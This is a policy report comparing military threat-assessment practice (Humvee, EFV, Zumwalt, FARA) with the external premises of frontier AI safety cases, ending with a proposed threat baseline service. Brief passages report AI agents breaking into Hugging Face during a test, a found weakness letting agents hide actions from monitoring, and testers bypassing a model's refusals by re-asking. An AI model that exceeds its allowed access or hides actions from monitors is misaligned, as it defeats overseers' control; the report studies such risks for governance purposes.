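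Gates announced on January 6, 2011, that he would recommend canceling the EFV. The program had already cost more than $3 billion, and building a fleet that could put 4,000 troops ashore would have cost another $12 billion. He also said that the services could handle the most plausible landings with new vehicles and existing systems used in new ways. The rationale that Feickert quotes does not mention roadside bombs or coastal missiles. Breaking Defense's *GAO Nitpicks Marine Amphibious Combat Vehicle* (2017) later listed bomb protection among the compromises that had proved too much for the Marines, so the threat probably contributed to the decision. But a cheaper and more reliable EFV with the same flat hull might well have survived the budget review.

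The Marines replaced it with the simpler Amphibious Combat Vehicle, which was designed with roadside bombs in mind. The new vehicle reached initial operational capability in late 2020, 17 years after the first roadside bombs in Iraq.

### The Zumwalt destroyer

The Navy started the Zumwalt program in the early 1990s, when it had just retired its last battleships and their heavy guns. *Navy DDG-1000 and DDG-51 Destroyer Programs* (O'Rourke, 2008) describes a ship that would work close to defended coasts and bombard targets inland, with a hull shaped to be hard to detect and two guns that could fire a special shell more than 60 nautical miles. Planners were therefore mainly concerned with an enemy on land with coastal defenses. They gave less weight to enemy submarines in mid-ocean and to ballistic missiles, which the Navy left mainly to other ships.

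The Navy planned to buy seven Zumwalt-class destroyers. In February 2008, it asked Congress for money for the third ship and a first payment on the fourth. On July 31, Navy officials told a House subcommittee that they wanted no more of them and would prefer to restart production of the Arleigh Burke class, an older destroyer designed with an emphasis on air defense. They attributed the decision to a changed threat assessment. In testimony to Congress, O'Rourke (2008) quoted a Navy spokesman who had said days earlier that the older ship better met the need for missile defense and anti-submarine warfare.

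This is the only one of the four cases in which officials publicly gave a threat assessment as their main reason. The speed of the reversal makes that explanation harder to accept at face value. The Navy had spent several years defending the Zumwalt against critics and rejecting proposals to build more Arleigh Burkes. Threats seldom change much between February and July, so it is more likely that the evidence had been accumulating and Navy leaders acted on it only that summer. The clearest public example from the period is the missile attack off Lebanon, which bears directly on a ship meant to operate near the shore. If that attack was the first evidence, the Navy took two years to respond.

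The Heritage Foundation's *Changing Course on Navy Shipbuilding* attributes the reversal to both the Navy's new analysis and increasing budget pressure. The Navy estimated that a seven-ship program would cost about $28.9 billion, including development. It also now said the Zumwalt could not defend other ships against aircraft or intercept ballistic missiles. A new threat can explain why those gaps had come to matter, but not why the Navy had wanted five more ships with the same gaps a few months earlier. O'Rourke suggested that Congress look into both the threat assessment and the availability of the analysis behind the Navy's new position.

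The Pentagon then partly overruled the Navy and had it support a third ship, which Congress funded. By 2008 the program had received about $6.9 billion for research and development, or roughly $1 billion per ship for a class of seven and $2.3 billion per ship for a class of three. The smaller class also made the guns' special shell extremely expensive, and the Navy gave up buying it in 2016. The threat assessment had concerned submarines and missiles, but the resulting decision also left the ship without ammunition for its original mission.

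The Navy is now fitting the ships with hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The missiles have a much longer range than the guns did, so a ship can attack without going as close to coastal defenses. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*, work on the first ship is about nine months behind schedule and the first live firing is due in 2027. That is 19 years after the Navy lost interest in the original mission.

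The Navy's preferred response to the new threat was also slow to arrive. The first destroyer of the restarted Arleigh Burke line entered service in 2017. The class's newest version, which carries a more powerful radar for air and missile defense, should reach IOC by the end of fiscal 2027, about three years later than first planned.

### The FARA helicopter

The Army started the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft (FARA) program in 2018 to fill the role of the Kiowa Warrior, a scout helicopter it had retired. In 2020 it picked designs by Bell and Sikorsky. A new crewed scout makes sense only if a helicopter can fly close enough to the enemy to find targets and return. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both sides lost helicopters to missiles fired from the ground, while small drones took over much of the scouting.

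On February 8, 2024, the Army announced that it was abandoning FARA after spending about $2 billion on it (Whitcomb, 2024, *US Army ends Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft program*). General Randy George, the chief of staff, said in the U.S. Army's *Army announces Aviation Investment Rebalance* that Ukraine had shown that "aerial reconnaissance has fundamentally changed." He said sensors and weapons on drones and in space were more widespread, longer-range and cheaper than ever.

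His statement supports two different arguments. One is that enemy sensors and weapons make a crewed scout more likely to be lost, which is a change in the threat. The other is that the US Army can use the same technology to scout without risking a crew, which would be a reason to cancel the helicopter even if enemy air defenses had stayed the same. The Army's fuller explanation fits the second argument better. In a passage included in FLYING's *Army Scraps Future Attack and Reconnaissance Aircraft Program*, the Army said a mix of existing aircraft, drones and satellites could provide the capability more affordably and effectively. It listed budget projections alongside technology and battlefield developments, and FlightGlobal called budget constraints a major factor.

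The Army canceled FARA two years after the invasion, which is fast for a Pentagon program. It also had less to lose than the Marine Corps did with the EFV. FARA was six years old and still at the prototype stage, with no production line to close and no units waiting for deliveries. The Marine Corps had spent more than $3 billion on the EFV when Gates canceled it, 23 years after the program began.

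FARA is a weak test of the VOLT report because Army leaders explained the decision by pointing to the war, which anyone could follow in the news. A classified assessment may have given them earlier or more detailed warning, but the public cannot know whether any such warning affected the date.

### What prompted the decisions

| Program | Early evidence against the assumed threat | Decision | Years between | Apparent prompt |
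|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humvee | Gulf War report on mines, November 1991 | First MRAP contracts, November 2006 | 15 | Casualties and repeated requests from commanders |
| EFV | Roadside bombs in Iraq, 2003 | Cancellation announced, January 2011 | 7 to 8 | Cost and unreliability |
| Zumwalt | Probably the missile attack off Lebanon, July 2006 | Navy reversal, July 2008 | 2 | A new threat assessment and budget pressure |
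| FARA | War in Ukraine, February 2022 | Cancellation, February 2024 | 2 | The war, new technology and budget pressure |

Cost was a reason to stop buying in three of the cases, and in two of them officials acted about two years after the evidence appeared. Responding to the threat in the MRAP case instead meant finding billions of dollars for a vehicle that no service had planned to buy. That response took longest and came only after heavy casualties. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with officials accepting bad news about a threat more readily when it also solves a budget problem. The EFV fits less well, because canceling it would have saved money from the start, but the Marine Corps saw it as essential to its main mission and kept trying to save it.

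New leaders may also have played a part. General James Amos had been commandant for less than three months when Gates canceled the EFV with his agreement. Admiral Gary Roughead had led the Navy for ten months when it turned against the Zumwalt, and General George had led the Army for under five months when it dropped FARA. The MRAP is a doubtful case because a new commandant took office in the month of the first contracts, but commanders had requested it under his predecessor.

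A service chief normally serves four years, so about a quarter of decisions should fall in a chief's first year by chance. If the four decisions were independent, at least three would do so about 5 percent of the time:

4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.05

This pattern is only suggestive, because such patterns are easy to find after looking at the dates. But a plausible explanation is that a new chief has not spent years defending the program to Congress and can drop it without contradicting his own testimony. If so, warnings may be most likely to be heard when someone new takes over, and an office that issues them should repeat its old ones then.

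This section includes these cases because the change became public, so they cannot show how often the system fails. Suppose a hundred programs faced a changed threat over these decades and ninety dealt with it quietly, through new mission data or a classified upgrade. Four cases from the other ten could look just like these. Officials also choose which reasons to publish, and they have good grounds not to tell an enemy which of its weapons worked.

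A single case can still show that a failure is possible. The Humvee shows that accurate warnings can circulate for more than a decade without leading to a purchase, and the EFV shows that a program can repeat its whole development phase and keep a hull that officials already know to be vulnerable. It is uncertain whether the VOLT report would have prevented either failure. In both cases the information was available and the problem was getting a decision, so a better written or more recent threat assessment would probably not have been enough. The rule that program managers must convene a board after a CIP breach is more relevant because it requires a named person to act.

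### Threats that move faster than programs

GAO's July 2026 assessment provides a normal pace of weapons development to compare with these threats. The 43 major programs that had reached IOC took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from program start. Another 17 had not reached it and were expected to take 149 months. The remaining 15 had either a classified date or none reported.

GAO's expected portfolio average of just over 12 years will probably rise. It omits six programs that have yet to set new dates, most of them because of extensive delays. Eight others kept their official date but postponed tests or production decisions that must come before it. A year earlier, GAO had put the average at almost 12 years, up 18 months from the year before.

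The insurgents in Iraq adapted much faster. The Marines began fielding the M1114 in September 2005, and by the following summer insurgents had shifted toward attacks from below. The average program lasts 12 years, so an enemy that adapts once a year can adapt twelve times during it. The war in Ukraine changed the Army's view of scouting in two years. Governments take much longer to develop a new destroyer radar or ballistic missile, so a 12-year program can keep up with some threats, but it has little chance against an enemy who needs only cheap parts and a new idea.

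The MRAP program came closer to matching the insurgents' pace, going from first contracts to 12,073 shipped vehicles in two years. The Amphibious Combat Vehicle reached IOC almost ten years after the EFV's cancellation. Unlike most programs, the MRAP program could buy vehicles already on the market that met most of the need. Under the lead-time rule, a program must start a fix before the time to breach becomes shorter than the time to field the fix, so the deadline for starting depends heavily on what is already available. The Marine Corps' early-2005 plan could still have met the mid-2006 threat, but a program started in early 2005 to invent the V-shaped hull could not have.

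The Pentagon's faster pathway for prototyping and fielding does not automatically offer the same advantage. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, and that programs were finishing the pathway without a capability troops could use. It recommended that programs start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed. Under that recommendation, programs would have to do much of the work of responding to a threat before it appeared, in laboratories and through small purchases like the ones the Army staff stopped in 2001.

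GAO also warns that programs working to requirements fixed years in advance risk delivering weapons that are already obsolete. The Army's M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle with a large gun, shows how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. The Army terminated it after more than seven years of development, under a 2025 memorandum that called for an end to buying obsolete systems. GAO attributes the termination to long delays from development problems that the program could not overcome. Both accounts may be right, since delays also give enemies more time to make a design obsolete.

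## What AI safety cases assume about the outside world

AI developers also judge their systems against an assumed enemy, but they rarely describe that enemy in one document. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case applies to deployment in a given context. For an AI model, that context includes the people who might misuse it, the other tools they have, and the defenses of their targets. Developers have published few complete safety cases, so most of their published assumptions about the outside world are in company policies and announcements.

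### Attackers, their tools and their targets

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary set of rules, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic has in mind an attacker with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from top programs, who would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps hundreds of leading specialists. The threshold therefore rests on an assumption about the outside world, that a shortage of experts is still the main barrier. If automated laboratories or another company's model ended that shortage, testing how well Claude replaces an expert would no longer measure the danger.

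Anthropic keeps part of this comparison fixed. To judge what the attacker would "otherwise" need, it suggests imagining a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so newer AI products don't lower the estimate of how much Claude helps.

Other arguments measure risk against the models already on the market. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it argued that they added only a little biological risk, partly because another open-weight model, which anyone could download, run and modify, already performed about as well. In a weapon program, a better enemy radar always weakens the claim that a bomber will survive. A better open model, however, strengthens a developer's claim that its own release adds little risk, even as it weakens any claim that attackers cannot get such help elsewhere. Several developers in a row could each be right that their own release adds little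 risk while the total risk keeps rising.

The security a developer needs can depend on politics. For its most serious thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. A company that has joined such a regime doesn't count as a threat to its rivals' weights. If it then left, its rivals would need stronger security even if their own systems hadn't changed.

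OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) includes a premise about outside defenses. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and gives the current security of internet infrastructure as one reason. It adopted the restriction after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026.

Some premises about defenses are false before anyone knows it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used in popular web software, while testing the company's defenses. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Anyone who assumed in March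 that Brotli was secure was wrong, and watching for new attackers or attack tools would not have revealed the mistake.

### How fast the premises move

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has repeatedly measured one of these premises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates models by the length of hacking task they can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16 minutes when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, per task.

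In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. In May, it reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had gone well beyond both trends, and that it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The length grows by a factor of 2^(interval / doubling time) between reviews, so the difference between the first two estimates matters a great deal to anyone who reviews a premise at fixed intervals.

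| Time between reviews | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |

The Space Force's intelligence center must update each threat module at least every two years. That interval may be tolerable for radars, but here it would leave the baseline wrong by a factor of 34.

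These figures illustrate the rates and don't predict the future, and AISI gives the same warning about its own curve. Leaving out any single model before Mythos Preview moves AISI's February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the test is becoming too easy to measure the newest models well. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, so AISI can tell that both models beat the trend but has little idea by how much. The token limit also makes every model look weaker than it would be if an attacker paid for more tokens.

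During this work AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, one corporate and one industrial. A threat baseline that tracked models only by product name would miss this improvement. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-protected company.

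The second measurement is how far open-weight models, which attackers can download, trail the best closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks. If Anthropic had argued in February that nobody could download a model with Opus 4.6's hacking skills, that premise would have lasted until June by this test.

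The range of four to seven months leaves out some variation. On the longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched only a model from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model at the time, so DeepSeek's gap on those attacks is wider than seven months. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that they cover only cyber capabilities and permit no inference about others. A biological safety case therefore can't use these results to support a gap of four to seven months.

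Safety cases' assumptions about attackers' resources depend on the price of using a model, which also changed. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with $1,000 could afford 80 such tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

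Even AISI's list of leading models went out of date quickly. AISI had found GLM-5.2 to be the strongest open-weight model at the time of testing. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3 on July 16, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

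Biological risk needs to be measured separately. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. This bears most directly on Anthropic's lower threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training who want to produce known weapons. Designing a new pathogen takes different expertise, so the finding is weaker evidence that the shortage of world-class specialists is ending.

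### Who supplies the facts and who reopens the argument

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its own experts choose and describe the threats, test the models and write the draft. They collect internal criticism and usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), then approve the report. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of its directors, asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information. Reviewers may dispute the company's premises, but Anthropic doesn't ask them to write their own threat assessment. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research center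 GovAI welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic treats one assumption about the outside world more strictly. If it justifies a decision largely by the risk that other companies' models already pose, it must compare its models with its competitors' and get explicit approval from its board and the trust. The assumption is then reviewed by people who did not write it, although most of them would have to rely on the company for the facts.

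Between reports, Anthropic must publish a further analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analyzed before, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Both requirements concern Anthropic's own models. If another developer releases a powerful open-weight model, Anthropic may respond sooner but doesn't have to until the next report. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later, so a premise can be about seven months old before Anthropic has to revisit it, which is as long as the upper end of AISI's gap for open models.

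Reviewing more often can make testing less thorough. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive evaluations from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

Anthropic has also rewritten its thresholds. In March 2025, it defined one threshold around models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. The current version, which concerns scarce expertise, dates from a May 2026 revision made "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The company publishes each change, so outsiders can see that a threshold has moved, which they can't do with a classified CIP. But the one-line reason doesn't identify what changed in the models or in the evidence about attackers, and a reviewer would need that information to judge whether the new threshold is better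 or just more convenient for the company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, called High and Critical, and the safeguards each requires. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened those safeguards in August 2026 because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. Both concerned OpenAI's own systems. The 2025 version of the framework also let OpenAI respond to an outside event, but by loosening its safeguards. If a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risks had really changed.

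In September, OpenAI moved closer to the defense model with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions.) The company regards full safety cases as an aspiration. According to 卜's Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must write a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and each senior leader on the review can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

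This last rule is stronger but narrower than the one for a CIP breach, which requires a program manager to hold a meeting while the weapon stays in use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or public release. Premises about outside attackers matter most after release, when people outside the company can access the model. OpenAI's November account of its process describes a required safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, but that review doesn't help if a premise fails a month later.

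METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study AI safety, tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes by late October. The review examined OpenAI's own defenses and did not cover what outside attackers could do.

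The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with outside facts more directly. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to collect information from sources other than their own model, such as market analyses, incident records and forecasts. They must update their report to the European Commission's AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their argument for accepting a risk no longer holds. The code's examples include serious incidents with similar models, so a developer could have to revise its report because of an accident with another company's model.

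The developer still supplies the facts and decides whether its grounds are reasonable. OpenAI explains how it meets the code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which mainly covers models it has released. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to checking at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revising them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise its risk.

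*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a more ambitious 2024 proposal by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, borrows from methods for self-driving cars. It suggests writing the argument in a form that software can partly check and tying the argument's claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with stated limits. When an indicator passes its limit, the system flags the affected claims for people to review. The paper tries the idea on a template for arguing that a model cannot do serious harm through cyber attacks. In such a case, one indicator could be the best cyber score of any open-weight model. If a claim held only up to a score of 60 and Kimi K3 reached 65, the software would flag the claim that day.

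The indicator works like a CIP and has the same weakness, because it covers only the premises that someone wrote down. Someone must also measure the outside world often enough to keep it current. Published company frameworks have so far adopted the simpler parts of the idea, which are regular reports and lists of events that require a new analysis. OpenAI's plan to pause training when a safety case may have failed comes closest to the rest.

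| Framework | Who supplies the outside facts | Who checks them | What forces a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: scaling policy and Risk Reports | Company experts | Company leaders, and outside reviewers in some cases | Three to six months, or a riskier model of its own |
| OpenAI: safety cases for training | Company staff | A dissenting colleague, then senior leaders | A problem that may invalidate the case |
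| EU code of practice | The developer, partly from public sources | The AI Office | Six months for the most capable models, or evidence that the argument has failed |
| Dynamic safety cases (proposal) | Whoever runs the indicators | People who review the flagged claims | An indicator passing its limit |

### Assessments that developers could already share

Several public bodies already assess threats that many developers face. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 advanced systems, in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, calls the report the most robust public evidence from a government body on how quickly advanced AI is progressing. Unlike a company's own threat team, AISI is independent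 of the developers whose models it tests. But it relies on them for early access to closed models, and it chooses its topics to inform governments, so its findings may not answer the question that a particular safety case depends on.

The two governments' joint assessment of Kimi K3 is more like a threat module. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a single model that any attacker might soon have, since its weights were due out by July 27, eleven days after its first release. It reports that Kimi K3 performed well below the strongest recent models on preliminary cyber tests. Any developer whose argument depends on how capable open models are could use this result without repeating the work.

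The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a wider scope, covering published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks and the available safeguards. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with backing from over 30 countries and international organizations. Its breadth and independence make it a good source for premises that change slowly, such as how attackers obtain materials. It appeared in February, two months before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Its editors had already issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was too slow.

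National cyber agencies assess the attackers themselves. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks were unlikely before 2027. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means roughly a 25 to 35 percent chance, so a safety case that assumed they would not happen would have misread the judgment. The attack on Hugging Face came 14 months later. Whether it counts as advanced is debatable, but any developer who had relied on the judgment would now want to know whether the NCSC still holds it.

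These bodies share information with one another. AISI works with the NCSC, which turns findings about AI into advice for businesses. But neither has a list of the safety cases that rely on its work, and AISI says it will update its cyber estimates "as the evidence develops" but gives no date. A developer must notice a new figure, recognize that one of its premises has failed, and decide to reopen its own safety case.

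In September 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI suggested that the international network of AI institutes develop common measurements and incident-reporting rules for the most advanced models. It also wants secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to exchange information on weaknesses and threats. The standards would be technical, and each government would decide whether to write them into law. OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing system or a required check before release.

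## What a threat baseline service for AI deployments would need

A threat baseline service would write, validate and update threat baselines for many systems and warn their owners of changes. Policy researchers have proposed several pieces of such a service, but none of their proposals starts from weapons acquisition or combines the pieces into one routine. The design below borrows from these proposals, each identified by name. The rest of the design is newly adapted from the defense model, and the numbers in its examples are invented unless a source is cited.

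### Published proposals

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) comes closest to describing such a service. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where US intelligence agencies and AI developers would exchange classified information. The center would write threat assessments, run classified tests of models and give companies a regular channel for reporting suspicious use. It would start with biological threats, because agencies and companies already have some ways to share information about cyber attacks.

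Hersman's immediate reason was a dispute in June 2026. On June 12, the US government made Anthropic take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a way around their safeguards that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access on June 30. Hersman argues that both sides improvised because they had no shared facts. She expects her center's assessments to shape developers' safeguards, but she doesn't connect the assessments to the claims in a safety case or require developers to act when an assessment changes.

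*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the Director of National Intelligence's office combine classified reporting with what developers tell CAISI, AISI's US counterpart. It also proposes indicators that would show when AI capabilities are nearing a level of national security concern, with responses decided in advance. This is much like a CIP, but the listed responses are government actions, such as tighter export controls, so a breach would not reopen any developer's safety case.

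*AI Integrity (2026)* recommends an information-sharing center under the Department of Homeland Security, where agencies would supply profiles of attackers and companies would report incidents. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already have a narrower arrangement. They agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

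### Threat modules that expire

An AI service could copy the defense library of threat modules but not its twenty-year forecasts or two-year updates. It might need separate modules on the hacking ability of open-weight models, the help novices can get with dangerous biology, and states that steal model weights. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft study of threats and security gaps in the buildings where developers train and run models, is already close to a module because any operator can use it.

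Each module would have an expiry date based on how fast its subject changes, perhaps three months for hacking with open-weight models and two years for the physical security of a data center. A safety case could not rely on an expired module until the service renewed it. Developers would then have a reason to press for timely updates, a reason that weapon programs lack when an old baseline suits them. But a backlog at the service could disrupt the whole industry, so the service should keep few modules and renew them reliably.

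Analysts can count a country's radars, but the people who might misuse an AI model are scattered and mostly unknown, and their number depends on how cheap and easy the tools are. A module on misuse would therefore have to describe groups and estimate how many people are in each, what they can do and spend, and how many could run an open-weight model themselves.

Developers hold much of the evidence. Hersman would have them share suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and signs of foreign targeting, but not logs that identify users. AISI notes that people can run copies of open-weight models on private systems beyond monitoring, so nobody can collect the same evidence for those models. The service would have to learn about these users mainly from the attacks they carry out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions one such case, in which researchers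 at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

### A validator that developers don't control

The Defense Intelligence Agency can validate a weapon's threat assessment because the Pentagon buys the weapon and writes the rules. Most AI deployments have no government buyer. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, but this access is voluntary and developers can withhold it. A validator that depends on developers for access may hesitate to report findings they dislike. Rosen and Covino want Congress to give CAISI a basis in law and at least $84 million a year.

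Developers need an outside check on their assumptions because some make their own precautions depend on their rivals' precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes a framework that recommends strong security for models able to automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. The developer's security then depends on how it judges its competitors, and it can save money by concluding that they are doing too little to justify the expense.

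CAISI and AISI could validate each other's modules. They have already produced something like a cross-check by both testing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI (2026) rated its cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, as AISI did on short hacking tasks. Agreement between two governments is better evidence than one company's claim. However, the institutes now also run joint tests on the same simulated network, and a flaw in that network would mislead both.

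### A report for each deployment

AI developers update their models every few months and put the same model into many products, so a full report for each product, like a weapon program's VOLT report, would overwhelm any validator.

A shorter document could serve most of the same purpose. The developer would list the external premises in its safety case and, for each one, name the module that supports it, the level at which the premise fails and the claim that fails with it. The validator would check those links, and similar deployments could share a list. The service would keep the lists in a register, which AISI lacks, so that it would know whom to warn when a module changed.

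Somebody would still have to make developers write the lists, and a government can use its purchasing to do so. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme in which federal agencies would buy only from authorized AI developers in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how industries such as nuclear power and chemicals enforce security. They expect the scheme's coverage to be limited, because a company that doesn't want federal business could ignore it. A condition attached to products would also miss the models that companies use only internally, which Rosen and Covino say are often more capable than the public ones. It would be better to attach the condition to the developer as a whole.

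### Numeric limits on the outside world

AI developers already use thresholds, but most apply to their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that capability thresholds have become the most common kind in biosafety. A critical intelligence parameter (CIP) is a threshold for an adversary's capabilities, and a safety case with external premises also needs thresholds of this kind.

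CAISI's scale for comparing models offers one way to write them. A difference of 400 points on it means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. Suppose a safety case requires every open-weight model to stay at least 100 points below the deployed model on cyber tasks:

odds ratio = 10^(100/400) ≈ 1.78

If the deployed model solves half of the tasks, its odds of solving a task are 1 to 1. An open-weight model 100 points lower has odds of 0.56 to 1 and solves about 36 percent. The developer can decide in advance whether its claim would still hold if help of that quality were available. If not, a limit of 200 points would keep the open model's success rate to about 24 percent.

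A single benchmark is a weak basis for such a limit. UK AISI and CAISI used only one benchmark, with 41 tasks, to place the open-weight model Kimi K3 on this scale, which made its score less certain than the others. For *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one cyber index. Such an index would be harder to distort.

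Radar range in kilometers means the same thing every year, but a limit expressed as an AI benchmark score stops distinguishing between models once most of them solve nearly every task. A limit expressed as a performance gap relative to a named model lasts longer, because testers can measure both models again on a harder benchmark. They need continued access to the named model, so its developer would have to keep a copy available after withdrawing it from sale.

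The price of an attack may need its own limit, since cheap tools matter most to people with little money. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. A safety case that assumed such attacks cost $10,000 would have failed. The result also poses a problem for defenders, because publishing the fixes helped the model build the attacks.

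### Four months of notice

A hypothetical company sells access to a model with strong hacking skills and blocks most users who try to misuse it. Its safety case also relies on blocked users being unable to get equal help elsewhere, because no open-weight model offers it. If that stops being true, the company plans to use its model to find and fix flaws in widely used software, so that attackers have less to exploit. This safeguard would take three months to put in place.

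Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its overall index of capability. If that gap applies here, the clock starts when the company releases its model:

4 months until an equal open model − 3 months for the safeguard = 1 month to detect, validate and warn

Under the lead-time rule for weapons, the service would have about thirty days to measure the company's model, forecast when open models will match it, have a second body check the forecast, and send the warning.

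Real assessments suggest this is barely possible. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published the main findings nine days later, so one assessment took the whole month. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out after only seven days, four days before the weights were due, but it relied on a small selection of tests.

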